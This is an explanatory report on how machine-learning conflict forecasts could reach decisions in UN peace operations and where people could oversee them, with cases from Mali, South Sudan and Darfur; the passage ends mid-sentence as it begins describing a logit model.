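# Human oversight of machine-learning conflict forecasts in peacekeeping

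## How a conflict forecast reaches a decision in a peace operation

A conflict-event forecast estimates how likely, or how deadly, violence will be in a given place over a given period. Machine-learning models, which find patterns in past records and project them forward, can produce such estimates for single districts and single weeks. A peace operation is a multinational mission, usually under the United Nations, that goes to a country to contain or help end an armed conflict. The Security Council has ordered many of these missions to protect civilians from attack, but a mission has too few patrols to watch every village. A forecast that correctly identified which villages were likely to be attacked in the coming week would be very useful to patrol planners.

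A wrong forecast could send patrols to the wrong place. This risk is why there is interest in human oversight, which means that the people responsible can understand a forecast, question it, overrule it and later review what they did with it.

In *Predict and prevent*, Duursma and Karlsrud define predictive peacekeeping as the use of tools and practices to predict where and when armed violence will occur, together with resulting changes in the decisions of a mission's leaders, especially about where to deploy staff. In *Predictive Peacekeeping* (2019), they explored the idea with records from the UN mission in Darfur and concluded that prediction helps only if it leads to action before the violence, such as a patrol, a deployment or a negotiation.

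Duursma and Karlsrud note that most early-warning tools in peacekeeping missions are still assessments by groups of experts. There is little direct evidence that a machine-learning forecast has changed a peacekeeping decision, so this account of how a forecast moves through a mission is partly inferred from the rules for other kinds of warning.

### Who decides

The Security Council sets a mission's mandate, and the Secretary-General gives responsibility for it to a head of mission, who is often a civilian. The UN Department of Peace Operations' *Authority, Command and Control in United Nations Peacekeeping Operations* (2019) gives the head of mission authority over everyone in the mission, including the soldiers, over whom that authority is exercised through a force commander. The force commander gives tasks to sector commanders, who direct the battalions and companies in their part of the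 country. The United Nations' *Lesson 1.6 How Peacekeeping Operations Work* (2025), part of the UN's core training for peacekeepers, still names the 2019 policy as the governing policy.

Who must agree to a response depends on its size. A battalion commander with delegated authority can change tomorrow's patrol route. Moving a company to another part of the country is a redeployment, for which the UN Department of Peace Operations expects the force commander to consult the chief of staff, the head of police and the director of mission support, and requires the head of mission's concurrence. The force commander alone assigns attack helicopters, but the director of mission support, a civilian, controls the transport helicopters that would carry troops to a distant village. Missions must have standing procedures for urgent cases. When these don't apply, acting on a forecast about a place far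 from any base may require agreement from people who have never seen the forecast.

The states that supply the soldiers are known as troop-contributing countries. Each country's contingent has a senior national officer, the contingent commander, who looks after pay, supplies and personnel. On paper, the home government controls only administrative matters like these. Soldiers under UN command must not act on instructions from home and must report any they receive to their UN superiors at once.

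The same policy nonetheless lets capitals contest how their troops are used. If the UN wants to use a unit in a way that departs from its national doctrine, for instance in its tasks or location, the contingent commander can object to the force commander and then to the head of mission. If they cannot settle the matter, it goes to the capital, which can raise it with the head of UN peacekeeping in New York. A state may also withdraw its contingent early if it gives adequate notice. Restrictions imposed by capitals have limited what missions do in practice. Moving a contingent somewhere more dangerous because of a forecast may therefore require the agreement of its government as well as the force commander.

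### Who informs them

Situational awareness is what a mission's personnel know about events around them, what those events mean and what may happen next. Two offices at mission headquarters supply most of it, with one focusing roughly on the present and the other on the future.

Under the UN Department of Peace Operations' *Joint Operations Centres (JOC)* (2019), the Joint Operations Centre's civilian, military and police staff monitor current events around the clock, collect and verify daily reports from every part of the mission, and reconcile the ones that conflict. Their horizon is "up to several days". The Joint Mission Analysis Centre (JMAC) has a longer horizon. It draws on many sources to produce integrated analysis and forward-looking assessments for the mission's leaders, and it is the most natural place to use a machine forecast.

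According to the UN Department of Peace Operations' *Joint Mission Analysis Centres (JMAC)* (2020), JMAC analysts do not normally recommend operational responses, though the mission's leadership can ask them to. The rule makes sense because analysts who favour a plan may shade their analysis to suit it. But it also means that the people best placed to understand a forecast would usually pass on a threat assessment and leave others to work out whether a forecast probability of 20 percent justifies moving a platoon.

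The force commander has a separate military intelligence branch, the U2, which studies threats to the troops and to civilians. The U2 and the JMAC are supposed to exchange information, and the department advises regular contact between their chiefs. In practice, sections share information more readily with the leadership than with each other. Duursma and Karlsrud attribute this to the standing a section gains from what it can tell the leadership, which sometimes makes it slow to share the same information with other sections.

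Community liaison assistants provide much of the knowledge that databases lack. Missions recruit them locally, and they work with village or neighbourhood security committees to gather reports of threats. Duursma and Karlsrud want any data-driven system to run alongside such networks. They fear that if budget cuts reduce face-to-face contact and staff rely on data instead, the mission will lose the contextual knowledge it needs to interpret the data.

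The UN Operations and Crisis Centre in New York receives the mission's daily report and urgent alerts. It also receives products such as the JMAC's weekly threat assessments if the head of mission consents. The centre keeps headquarters informed and advises missions on how to run their operations centres, but it does not command troops. The UN leaves more command decisions to the field than some other organisations do.

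### From a patrol to the database

A mission might base a forecast on the records in SAGE (Situational Awareness Geospatial Enterprise), a database where missions log incidents and activities. Its rollout began in 2015, according to *New Technologies and the Protection of Civilians in UN Peace Operations* (Sarfati 2023), a study for the think tank International Peace Institute. By 2023, every peacekeeping mission used it except those in Western Sahara and Lebanon. It covers armed attacks, troop movements, demonstrations, abductions and rising tension between communities. The Joint Operations Centre is its custodian.

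In an invented but typical case, a patrol reaches a village where residents say that men on motorcycles came in the night, burned two houses and drove off the cattle. The patrol leader tells the company, and the report passes through battalion and sector to the military operations centre at headquarters. Staff there or in the Joint Operations Centre record the date, location, type of incident, victims and suspected perpetrators. A community liaison assistant also phones in the raid, using another name for the village, and a civil affairs officer creates a second record. Operations centre staff have to notice that both records describe the same raid. They include it in the daily report, which the chief of staff approves and which goes to UN Headquarters in New York. An analyst in the Joint Mission Analysis Centre (JMAC) compares the raid with others that month.

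Every field in that record depends on someone's judgement, and those judgements shape any model trained on the database. Staff have to decide, for example, whether an incident was cattle theft, a clash between communities or an attack on civilians, and whether herders who carry rifles count as civilians. Sarfati found that missions often had no standard definitions of civilians, categories of incident or types of perpetrator, and that different sections entered data by different methods. As a result, the data contained duplicates and discrepancies. Human rights officers keep a separate database with strong reporting standards, but no protocol governed which of their data should be entered into SAGE. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, one officer managed the data on the hundreds of incidents that staff logged each day.

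Some missions have built tools that use the records. The mission in Mali had a dashboard on the protection of civilians that drew data from SAGE three times a day. Mission staff used it to look for a link between troop rotations and incidents involving civilians, and found none. This analysis was useful, but it described past incidents rather than forecasting new ones.

SAGE also does not let users import outside data, such as the location of water points or grazing routes. Unite Aware, a newer platform, is meant to help by gathering a mission's datasets into one interface for maps and reports. (The names overlap because the UN Department of Peace Operations was already calling SAGE the Unite Aware "Incidents" tool in 2019.) The first attempt to introduce the platform, in the Central African Republic in 2019, went badly because staff had too little training and maintenance was poorly planned.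 A second attempt there, and one in Cyprus, had more people supporting them. In 2023 the platform was still in its pilot phase and had shown no clear results in protecting civilians.

Sarfati concluded that the UN's existing data could at best support analysis of past events and general trends, not prediction. Sarfati interviewed UN officials but did not test a model, so the conclusion is strong evidence about the state of the records and weaker evidence about what a model could extract from them. Duursma and Karlsrud are more hopeful and think that machine learning on SAGE data makes predictive peacekeeping feasible.

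### The parts of a forecast

Suppose a model forecasts a 20 percent probability that an armed group will kill at least one civilian in a certain district between Monday and Sunday. The forecast gives a place, a time window, a type of event and a probability. The district may contain fifty villages, but a patrol can visit only two. A killing of civilians by an armed group calls for a different response from a riot or a battle between two armies. The 20 percent figure is sound if about one in five such forecasts comes true, so a week without a killing does not prove it wrong.

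To turn forecasts into warnings, somebody has to choose a threshold, the probability at which the mission will treat a forecast as a reason to consider action. Three quantities show the effect of this choice. The base rate is how often the forecast event happens across all the places and periods considered. Precision is the share of warnings that are followed by the event. Recall is the share of events that are preceded by a warning.

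Imagine a country of 200 districts, in four of which an armed group kills civilians during the week. The base rate is 2 percent. With these invented figures, one and the same model could give any of these results:

| Threshold | Districts with a warning | Districts with both a warning and a killing | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 40 | 4 | 10 percent | 100 percent |
| 10 percent | 10 | 3 | 30 percent | 75 percent |
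| 30 percent | 3 | 2 | 67 percent | 50 percent |

At the lowest threshold, the mission misses no killings, but nine in ten warnings are false alarms. At the highest, most warnings are correct, but half the killings occur without one. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a model that never issued a warning would be useless, yet correct about 196 of 200 districts, or 98 percent. Precision also has to be judged against the base rate. When killings occur in only 2 percent of districts, a precision of 10 percent is five times what a mission would achieve by choosing districts at random.

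A patrol is worth sending when *p* × *B* is greater than *D*, where *p* is the probability of an attack, *B* is the harm the patrol would prevent if an attack were coming, and *D* is the downside of sending it. The threshold probability should therefore be *D*/*B*. If the patrol would prevent harm twenty times as great as its downside, the mission should act at 5 percent. Nobody in a mission can measure either quantity reliably, since the downside includes the danger to the soldiers and to the villages they leave unprotected. But any threshold implies a ratio between the two, even if nobody has thought about it. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding how many unneeded patrols the mission should accept to avoid missing one massacre, and a programmer has no special competence to decide that.

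The time window needs as much care, because it changes both the probability and how the forecast can be used. If a district has a 2 percent chance of an attack in any one week, and the weeks are independent, it has about an 8 percent chance over four weeks and about a 65 percent chance over a year. Violence tends to cluster, so the true yearly figure would be lower. All three figures describe the same level of danger, but a reader who sees only "65 percent" may think an attack is imminent.

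Commanders can, in principle, use a forecast for the coming days or weeks to redirect a patrol, but it can also arrive too late for them to act. Duursma and Karlsrud cite an inspection report which found that UN missions took 2.8 days on average to react to attacks on civilians. A mission that responded no faster to a warning would get little from a three-day forecast. Monthly forecasts suit slower decisions, such as where to put a temporary base or hold a reserve. Yearly forecasts are relevant to budgets, troop numbers and the mandate, but are almost no use to a battalion commander who needs to know about a particular day.

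### Where people can exercise oversight

People can oversee a forecast and its use at five points: when they record the data, set the model and its threshold, interpret the output, decide on action, and review the result.

Recording comes first because errors there are the hardest to see later. In the Mali mission, an informal committee from its various sections jointly reviewed, verified and approved the entries in SAGE. Sarfati reports that this took a lot of time and still lacked clear categories and user guidance. A committee can also check only what someone has reported. Duursma and Karlsrud report that when researchers compared UN records from Darfur with data from media reports, the UN records were less complete in areas without peacekeepers. A district may look calm because nobody was there to record incidents. If the mission then relies on forecasts that lead it to send patrols to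 districts with fuller records, the gap in the records could widen.

Neither the command policy nor the policy on operations centres gives anyone the job of setting a model's threshold. The nearest equivalent is that the head of mission and the leadership team set the information priorities the JMAC must follow. With a modest extension of this role, they could also decide which events the model should forecast and how many false warnings to accept in order to miss fewer attacks. Otherwise, whoever builds the software will make those decisions.

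Mission staff interpret a forecast by comparing it with information the model lacks. A JMAC analyst might know that the forecast rose in one district because patrols from a new base now report incidents that previously went unrecorded. A liaison assistant might know that two chiefs made peace on Friday. Local knowledge can correct a forecast at this stage. A forecast can also draw attention to a district that everyone at headquarters had stopped thinking about.

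The commanders and the head of mission decide what action to take. Several missions have used an early-warning app, built on SAGE, that let staff alert every relevant section to an incident and ask for recommendations. Sarfati reports that alerts had to pass through many layers before they went out, and that the training was onerous for troops who rotate so often. There was also concern about whether peacekeepers would be answerable for failing to respond to a warning. People raised these alerts after an incident, but machine forecasts would have to pass through the same layers and would raise the same concern about accountability.

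It is hard to tell afterwards whether a forecast was right. If a patrol goes to a village and nothing happens, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have deterred the attackers, and the incident log looks the same in both cases. To learn from its forecasts, a mission would have to record each one together with the decision, the reason for it and the outcome, including in places where it received a warning and sent nobody. SAGE records activities as well as incidents, so some of this data may already exist.

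Suppose a mission's only safeguard is a rule that a commander must sign before troops move on a machine forecast. The rule keeps orders inside the chain of command and fixes who answers for them, but whether it amounts to oversight depends on what the commander can do before signing. A force commander might receive a map with ten districts in red. Nothing on the map shows that one district's score rests on duplicate records of a single raid, or that another threshold would have coloured forty districts, or three. The commander can overrule the forecast but has little evidence for doing so. Refusing is also personally riskier, since a commander who ignores a warning and then loses a village will face questions that one who sent a patrol unnecessarily will not. In those conditions, a signature may show only that the commander received the map. It does not protect against over-reliance, which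 means following a machine's output when other available evidence should have led to a different decision.

A commander who knew the area well, had an independent assessment from the JMAC and had time to telephone the battalion could exercise real judgement, but only about the ten districts shown in red on the map. In the example above, with the threshold at 10 percent, one of the week's four killings takes place in a district that never turned red, so the commander receives no warning about it and has nothing to sign.

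## Warnings and inaction in Mali and South Sudan

Peace operations already receive warnings from villagers, patrols and their own analysts. Their responses to those warnings are the baseline for judging a machine forecast. More and earlier warnings should save lives if good warnings usually lead to protection, but a better forecast may change little if missions often fail to protect anyone despite a good warning.

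A warning can fail to produce a response because the people able to act never hear of the danger, which is a failure of information, or because they misjudge it, which is a failure of interpretation. In a failure of authority, nobody is clearly entitled to order a response, or orders conflict. In a failure of capacity, the mission lacks the troops, vehicles or access it needs. In a failure of will, people who could act decide against it. A forecast supplies information and may help with interpretation. It can ease a lack of capacity if it arrives early enough for the mission to move troops. It has no obvious effect on authority or will.

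### How often missions responded to attacks

The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), which audits and evaluates the organisation's work, published *Evaluation of the implementation and results of protection of civilians mandates* in 2014. The evaluation covered eight missions with such mandates: those in Abyei (a territory claimed by both Sudan and South Sudan), Côte d'Ivoire, Darfur, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti, Lebanon, Liberia and South Sudan. It left out Mali, where the mission had begun only in April 2013. The evaluators analysed the Secretary-General's reports to the Security Council, sent each mission a questionnaire and held 170 interviews with mission staff, diplomats, host governments and civil society groups.

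The Secretary-General's reports from 2010 to 2013 described 507 incidents involving civilians. Missions reported an immediate response to 101 of them, or 20 percent. The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services counted any political or military intervention during the attack as an immediate response. The response rate was 68 percent in Abyei, 26 percent in the Congo and under 10 percent in Haiti and South Sudan. In the ten deadliest attacks, each of which killed at least 100 civilians, no mission reported a response during the killing.

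In most cases, peacekeepers were not at the site and did not reach it during the attack. A correct forecast could have helped most in these cases, because the mission might have sent a patrol to the village beforehand. But when peacekeepers were present, they almost never used force. Only four missions said they had ever fired a warning shot, and only three had ever fired a shot intended to kill.

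The 20 percent figure is a share of attacks, not of warnings, and OIOS did not record how many of the 507 attacks followed a warning. The count also leaves out attacks that peacekeepers deterred, an effect that OIOS considered enormous but impossible to measure. In December 2011, for instance, about 8,000 armed youths marched on the South Sudanese town of Pibor, and the mission moved armoured vehicles into position beside the national army to turn them back. The same youths had just destroyed the neighbouring town of Likuangole, where UN troops were present and did not use force.

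OIOS attributed the passivity in part to what it called a de facto dual line of command. Interviewees from governments, UN headquarters and the missions consistently said that some troop-contributing countries had imposed written or unwritten restrictions, known as national caveats, that effectively ruled out the use of force. Commanders in the field routinely consulted their capitals when they received an order, and followed the advice even when it contradicted the force commander. Several commanders confirmed this to the evaluators.

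This evidence comes from interviews, and OIOS could not say how many orders contingents had refused. It knew of no refusal that had been reported to the Security Council or even included in a mission's routine reports to New York. Officers reportedly preferred to keep good relations with the contingents. The two UN departments that then ran peacekeeping disputed the finding, saying that command problems were "exceedingly rare" and that they dealt with them promptly by talking to the governments concerned. They also objected that OIOS had defined force too narrowly, leaving out military work such as escorting civilians and securing areas. Neither side had good data on how often contingents refused orders, since headquarters would see few refusals if missions didn't report them.

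The draft evaluation recommended that headquarters take up each refusal with the government involved and regularly report the outcomes to the Security Council. After the departments objected, the published version said only that the Secretary-General "may consider" informing the Council when the problem is systemic or material. According to OIOS's *Inspection of the performance of missions' operational responses to Protection of Civilians* (2018), a 2017 review still treated non-response as a central issue.

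The dual line of command also affects how much notice a commander needs. One commander defined the tactical information he lacked as "information we can use for the next five hours". If a contingent must first consult its capital, it loses some of those hours before it can move. A week-ahead forecast would leave more time for consultation, but it would describe the threat less precisely.

### The intelligence unit in Mali

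The mission in Mali followed a rebellion in the north, a coup and a French military intervention. African countries supplied most of the soldiers who patrolled, while European countries supplied specialists such as helicopter crews and special forces. The head of UN peacekeeping, Hervé Ladsous, asked for better intelligence, and in March 2014 European states began to staff the new All Sources Information Fusion Unit (ASIFU).

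An article by the Dutch cavalry regiment Huzaren van Boreel (2015) traces ASIFU's origins to the Brahimi report, a 2000 review of UN peacekeeping. The report listed a lack of information and an inability to respond to information as separate problems. ASIFU was meant to address the lack of information.

*The Evolution of Peacekeeping Intelligence* (Rietjens and Dorn, 2017) draws on 93 interviews and a field visit in late 2015 to describe how the unit worked. Most of the interviewees were Dutch, so it covers European frustrations more fully than the African battalions' views of the newcomers.

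ASIFU's headquarters in Bamako, the capital, grew from 30 officers to about 70 by the end of 2015. It commanded a mostly Dutch company in Gao, in the east, and a Swedish task force in Timbuktu. The Dutch company talked to local people, flew drones and filmed from its vehicles. The Swedes focused on immediate threats such as roadside bombs, and their forensic experts identified several suspects. A small section in Bamako searched social media.

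Despite their equipment, the Dutch had difficulty collecting information. They needed almost half a year to get their drones approved because UN officials checked them as ordinary aircraft. The officials' questions included whether the rear wheel worked, although the drones had none. Few soldiers in the Dutch company spoke adequate French, and interpreters for local languages such as Bambara and Tamasheq were scarce.

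The analysts combined all this into long reports on armed groups, smuggling routes, tensions between tribes and Malians' opinion of the mission. Every three months they produced a Quarterly Outlook, which used scenarios to estimate how the country would develop. They also assessed which places had the greatest potential for violence. Researchers have separately tested quantitative tools on Mali, but the analysts made these conflict forecasts by human judgement. How the mission treated them is still a useful guide to how a machine's forecasts might be treated.

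Many of the people who needed ASIFU's information could not see it. The unit stored it in TITAAN, a Dutch system that followed NATO's classification rules. Only cleared personnel from NATO countries could use it, and most of the mission's troops, including its first force commander, came from elsewhere. Analysts had to spend time declassifying anything meant for other readers. TITAAN could not exchange data with SAGE, the missions' incident database, so staff would have had to enter everything twice. In 2014 Ladsous persuaded Mauritania's president to provide two intelligence officers, and only later realised that they could not join the unit because its information was restricted to NATO countries.

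Sweden, the second-largest contributor to ASIFU, was outside NATO at the time and had no direct access to the database either. The Swedish task force in turn sent headquarters its finished reports but withheld the raw reports from individual sources. Governments were thus restricting information as well as the use of troops. The UN regarded the withholding as a national caveat, and ASIFU's Dutch commander could not make his Swedish subordinate hand over the raw reports.

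Rietjens and Dorn describe the result as stovepiping, meaning that information travelled up within each unit but not across to other units. They attribute it partly to technical barriers such as TITAAN and partly to the separate chains of command for soldiers and civilians. ASIFU, the JMAC and the UN's security department also competed to be the first to bring the leadership something important, and ASIFU and the force commander's own intelligence branch both believed that they were in charge of military intelligence. A coordination board set up in 2015 brought the units together every week but could not give them orders.

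The African battalions had language skills and cultural knowledge that the Europeans lacked, but ASIFU received little information from them. Rietjens and Dorn mention illiteracy among some soldiers, unfamiliarity with Western reporting methods and the habit of reporting through national chains of command. *Inequality hampers intelligence gathering in Mali*, a policy brief from the Danish Institute for International Studies, adds a lack of trust between European and African forces. Many African contingents treated intelligence as a matter for commanders, so a patrol's discovery might pass by word of mouth from one commander to the next and reach the force commander before his intelligence staff knew of it. Warnings can travel quickly this way, but they may leave nothing in a database for a model to learn from.

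Better sharing would not have removed the main obstacle to action. The force commander and his sector commanders wanted to know about current threats, especially on the roads that supplied their bases, while most of ASIFU's reports looked months ahead. Headquarters also lacked the means to follow up longer-term estimates, because most units were struggling to supply and protect themselves. *Employing comprehensive intelligence*, a later chapter on the same mission, similarly treats the match between what a mission can find out and what it can do as crucial to success.

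Some warnings did lead to action. Dutch special forces, who answered directly to the force commander, visited remote communities and gave local leaders their telephone numbers. They once reported that two groups were about to fight and that only the presence of UN troops was holding them back. They warned that heavy fighting, possibly with civilian deaths, would follow if the troops left. Rietjens and Dorn give this as an example of how the direct link let the force commander react promptly. The warning was specific and came from a source he trusted, and troops were already in place.

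In separate work on the Mali mission, Duursma distinguishes four difficulties that analysts face. Uncertainty means having too few facts, and complexity means having more facts than staff can process. Ambiguity means lacking a framework to make sense of the facts, while equivocality means having several frameworks that lead to conflicting conclusions. Duursma links uncertainty and complexity to supporting commanders in the field. Ambiguity and equivocality matter more for strategic questions, such as whether a mission's mandate still suits the conflict.

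A machine-learning model helps most with complexity, because it can process far more records than an analyst can read. It helps much less with uncertainty when nobody is collecting records. ASIFU's leaders sent no reconnaissance company to Kidal, in the far north, because it was too dangerous, although Duursma notes that Kidal arguably needed one most. A probability of violence also does not show whether the armed men near a village are jihadists, bandits or a local militia, and a mission needs to know this before it decides whether to send a mediator or a platoon.

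A forecast built only from unclassified records would have avoided TITAAN's restrictions but would have left out what ASIFU's sources knew. It would still have gone to a headquarters with few troops to spare.

### Ogossagou, February 2020

Ogossagou is a village in central Mali whose Dogon and Peuhl neighbourhoods are 300 metres apart. In March 2019 attackers killed about 150 people there, and the Malian army then stationed about 40 soldiers in the village. A second massacre took place on 14 February 2020. Human Rights Watch (2020) reconstructed it from interviews with 18 people, including ten witnesses.

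At about 3 p.m. on 13 February, villagers saw the soldiers packing up their tents. No replacements arrived. Community leaders began calling officials, and from about 7 p.m. they reported armed men gathering in the Dogon neighbourhood, as they had before the first massacre. Village leaders also called UN staff and a UN hotline in the regional capital, Mopti, and learned that peacekeepers were on their way. Several dozen Senegalese peacekeepers were at a temporary base 30 kilometres away. A person who later attended a meeting of government and UN officials told Human Rights Watch, "I've never seen an alert as loud and widely disseminated like this."

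Accounts differ on what the peacekeepers did next. Capital FM's *Mali village scarred by February 14 massacre* (2020) quotes a mission spokesman as saying that 50 of them arrived shortly before two in the morning, more than six hours after the tip-off. They patrolled the village, saw "no sign of danger" and went on to nearby villages, he said. Three witnesses said that a UN convoy passed at about four. According to them, it did not stop in the Peuhl neighbourhood, although villagers were signalling with flashlights, and it halted only briefly on the Dogon side. They said the Senegalese commander later explained that his men had not seen the lights, and that Dogon men had told them Ogossagou was further down the road.

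The attack began soon after five. Malian troops and peacekeepers arrived about three hours later. The United Nations' *Situation in Mali* (2020) reports at least 37 people dead, six injured and 20 missing. In a statement that day, the UN mission, MINUSMA (2020), said it had sent a quick reaction force as soon as it learned of the attack. According to its spokesman's timeline, the mission had already known of the danger for at least nine hours.

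Most of the blame fell on the Malian army. According to The African Mirror's *U.N. says Mali army chief left village unprotected before massacre*, a UN report found that the general in command had falsely assured his superiors that the unit would stay until its replacement arrived. Experts reporting to the UN Security Council attributed the massacre to the army's negligence and failure to act (United Nations, 2020).

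The villagers' warning was better than anything a conflict model could be expected to produce, because they named the village, the night, the likely attackers and the likely victims. A model that raised the district's weekly probability of an attack from 5 to 20 percent would have added almost nothing. The UN's delay suggests a lack of capacity, although the accounts do not explain why 50 soldiers took more than six hours to arrive. The patrol may then have misread the situation, either by assuming that a quiet village was safe or by failing to identify the village at all. A phone number for one of the leaders who had raised the alarm, and an interpreter to make the call, would have helped the patrol more than a forecast.

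A forecast might have helped earlier, if it had led the mission to keep its own troops in Ogossagou in January. But the army had a post there because everyone already knew the village was at risk. The new development was the army's departure, which villagers reported as it happened.

Ogossagou is known because the attack took place. Nobody has counted the nights when villagers called the same hotline and no attackers came, so the precision of these human warnings is unknown. If it was low, a duty officer had some reason to treat one more call as routine, and a forecast might have helped identify the urgent calls. That is the strongest case for a model here. To test it, a mission would have to log every warning it received, including the false ones.

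### Juba, July 2016

In South Sudan, the warning came weeks before the violence. A fragile peace agreement had brought Riek Machar, the former first vice-president, back to the capital, Juba, to share power with President Salva Kiir. Fighting between their forces from 8 to 11 July 2016 ended the arrangement. The Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, then ordered an independent special investigation led by Patrick Cammaert, a retired Dutch general, whose team held 67 interviews. Ban (2016) sent the Security Council a summary of the findings in *Letter dated 1 November 2016 from the Secretary-General*.

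Machar returned with more than 1,200 fighters, who took up positions less than a kilometre from UN House, the mission's headquarters. More than 27,000 displaced people were living in two protection sites beside UN House. The head of mission and generals in the government's army had objected strongly to placing the fighters so close, but international mediators considered it a necessary compromise to secure the peace agreement. The head of mission saw the danger but lacked the authority to prevent it. A forecast of renewed fighting might have strengthened the objection, but the mediators had already heard arguments about that risk, and the forecast would still have had to outweigh their fear of losing the agreement.

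In the weeks before the violence, the mission received what Cammaert's team called timely and accurate signs that fighting would resume, and warning that it would take place near UN House. The mission still failed to prepare for the foreseeable risks of displaced people fleeing into the UN compound, the government restricting the mission's movements, and the compound being caught in crossfire. Watchtowers and defensive positions could barely stop small-arms fire.

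The mission had the information but did not work out what it meant for its own walls, gates and troops, or plan accordingly. A more exact date would have helped a little, but several weeks were enough time to fill sandbags and rehearse. Many of the mission's scenarios included the possibility that the government would block the roads, yet nobody turned this into a clear plan. A model that forecasts the probability of fighting would not have produced one.

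More than 1,800 infantry from China, Ethiopia, India and Nepal were at UN House. The force commander put the Chinese battalion's commander in charge of all of them, in addition to his own battalion, and told him to keep a command link to the sector headquarters at another UN base across the city, which the fighting had cut off. The contingents received multiple orders, some of which conflicted. Cammaert's team blamed this confusion and a lack of leadership on the ground for much of the poor performance that followed. No forecast could have fixed this failure of authority. Rehearsing the command arrangements beforehand could have exposed the problem, and the investigators recommended that all missions do so regularly.

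Chinese troops abandoned some of their defensive positions at one of the protection sites at least twice, on 10 and 11 July. The danger they faced helps explain this, along with any lack of will. Both sides were using heavy weapons, sometimes within metres of UN House, and two Chinese peacekeepers died. Bullets, mortars and rockets hit 182 buildings in the compound. The mission had failed to improve its weak defences, and this made it more dangerous to stay at a post.

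The attack on Terrain camp raises harder questions about willingness to act. About 70 civilians, including UN staff and aid workers, were in the camp, a private compound 1.2 kilometres from UN House, when government soldiers broke in on 11 July. The soldiers killed, raped and beat people there. The times below come from the summary Ban sent to the Council.

| Time | What the mission knew | What the mission did |
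|---|---|---|
| 11 July, about 15:30 | Residents reported that soldiers were looting and breaking into their rooms | The Joint Operations Centre repeatedly requested a quick-reaction force, and every contingent refused, saying its troops were fully committed |
| During the attack | The government's highest-ranking general had provided a liaison officer to help a UN force reach the camp | No force set out |
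| By 20:40 | National security officers had brought out most residents, but three foreign aid workers were missing | It made no attempt to send a force that evening |
| 21:00 to 22:00 | One of the three women telephoned UN security for help | The officer was dismissive and did not ring back when her phone credit ran out, and nobody logged the call |
| Overnight | The women were still missing | The Joint Operations Centre planned a force for first light, but none left |
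| 12 July, about 07:00 | A private security company collected the women | |

The mission knew about the attack because residents were reporting it as it happened. Part of the problem was that the Joint Operations Centre could ask contingents for troops but could not order them to go. The contingents blamed a lack of capacity. This claim had some basis, since thousands of displaced people had entered the compound and armed soldiers were on the road outside the main gate. But Cammaert's team found that the mission had underused its infantry, and the general's offer of a liaison officer gave it a possible way through the checkpoint. By late evening, no military obstacle prevented the officer who had dismissed the woman's telephone call from calling her back.

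The mission's willingness to act is easier to judge from its conduct after the fighting. On 2 September, attackers assaulted a woman metres from the entrance to a protection site, in full view of UN troops and police, who did not react to her screams. Nearby UN staff officers intervened and prevented a further assault. More than two months after the crisis, the mission was still not conducting regular foot patrols or going outside its perimeter at night. Soldiers looked out through the small windows of armoured vehicles. A forecast of which paths around the site were most dangerous for women could have guided patrols, but only if soldiers had been willing to patrol on foot.

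Looters also took $29 million worth of food and equipment from a World Food Programme warehouse over more than three weeks. The agency had asked for UN protection before the crisis, but the mission had not provided it. Ban asked for the force commander's replacement, as Besheer (2016) reported in *Investigation* when the findings came out.

### Why contributing states are cautious

The governments that supply troops have some strong reasons for restraint, the most obvious being danger. Contributing countries told OIOS that the risks to peacekeepers had risen above what they were willing to accept, and several preferred political work and prevention to the use of force. In Mali, more than 50 peacekeepers died and 200 were injured between 2013 and 2015, according to Rietjens and Dorn. They also describe a February 2016 attack on the UN camp in Kidal that killed six Guinean peacekeepers and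 wounded 30 others. A balloon with a high-resolution camera, intended mainly to warn of attacks, was flying above the camp at the time.

OIOS noted that UN data suggested no peacekeeper had died while standing between attackers and vulnerable civilians. But peacekeepers had tried this so rarely that the data cannot show how dangerous it would be.

A lack of troops and equipment is another reason for inaction. Missions told OIOS that they lacked firepower and aircraft, that armed groups outnumbered them and that their territory was too large. In eastern Mali, the Dutch intelligence company had an area of about 170,000 square kilometres, but its teams worked mainly in and around one city. Placing many small bases near known trouble spots can leave fewer troops for an emergency, because local people and aid agencies value the bases and resist closing them. By 2014 the Congo mission had concluded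 that spreading its soldiers thinly had failed to protect people, and it was moving to larger, more mobile groups. A reliable forecast could help a mobile reserve most, because it needs to know where to go, while a dispersed force has less choice. The mission would still need helicopters or passable roads to get there in time.

Security Council mandates authorise missions to use force against an "imminent threat" to civilians, but contributing countries did not agree on what that meant. They also lacked adequate guidance for hard cases, such as a fight between two armed groups in a crowded town or a situation where force might provoke reprisals. Host governments bear the main responsibility for protecting their people, and a mission that confronts government soldiers risks losing the consent it depends on. Local commanders are therefore likely to refer such decisions upwards, which causes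 delay. A 20 percent chance of an attack somewhere in a district within a week would probably not count as an imminent threat, but it could justify a patrol or a visit from a mediator, neither of which requires permission to use force.

In a confidential UN survey in 2013, troops also said they feared being court-martialled, sent home, docked pay or even prosecuted by the International Criminal Court if others judged their use of force excessive. "There are penalties for action, but no penalties for inaction," one interviewee told OIOS. The International Peace Institute's *OIOS Factsheet* (2020) notes that the remark is widely quoted in policy debates.

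Fear of blame may therefore lead a commander to send a patrol after a machine's warning, but not to order the patrol to fight. A commander could send vehicles through every district marked red on a map and record that the mission had acted, yet still leave the villagers exposed. There is no evidence that the patrol near Ogossagou was sent only for the record, but a mission that counted only patrols sent would have recorded it as a response.

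A forecast that shows a mission where civilians need protection could also help a troop-contributing government argue that its soldiers should stay away. To deal with such reservations in advance, Cammaert's team recommended that contributing states confirm in writing that their troops were willing and able to patrol on foot by day and night, to use the rules of engagement fully and to protect civilians. If a government refused, planners would at least know before the next warning which contingents they could send.

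## Forecasts from peacekeepers' own records in Darfur, Congo and the Central African Republic

The warnings in Ogossagou and Juba came from people who could see the danger. UN missions also hold years of incident records, and three projects have tried to show that similar data can produce forecasts. The first studied Darfur and is the only one that clearly used peacekeepers' own records. The second covered Congo, the Central African Republic and Somalia, and the third produced monthly warnings for the Central African Republic. The projects' published accounts describe no case in which a mission moved troops because of a model's output.

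### Darfur

The JMAC of the joint African Union and UN mission in Darfur, a region of western Sudan, logged violent incidents. Duursma and Read (2017) obtained 18 months of these records through an African Union panel. They used methods from epidemiology to study where armed clashes clustered and what raised the risk of them, as epidemiologists do for disease.

They compared the clashes on the map with points scattered completely at random. Over short distances the clashes clustered, while over longer distances they were more spread out than random points would be. The researchers then divided the data into months and localities (Sudanese administrative districts), and used a logit model to estimate the probability of violence. In simplified form, such a model is:

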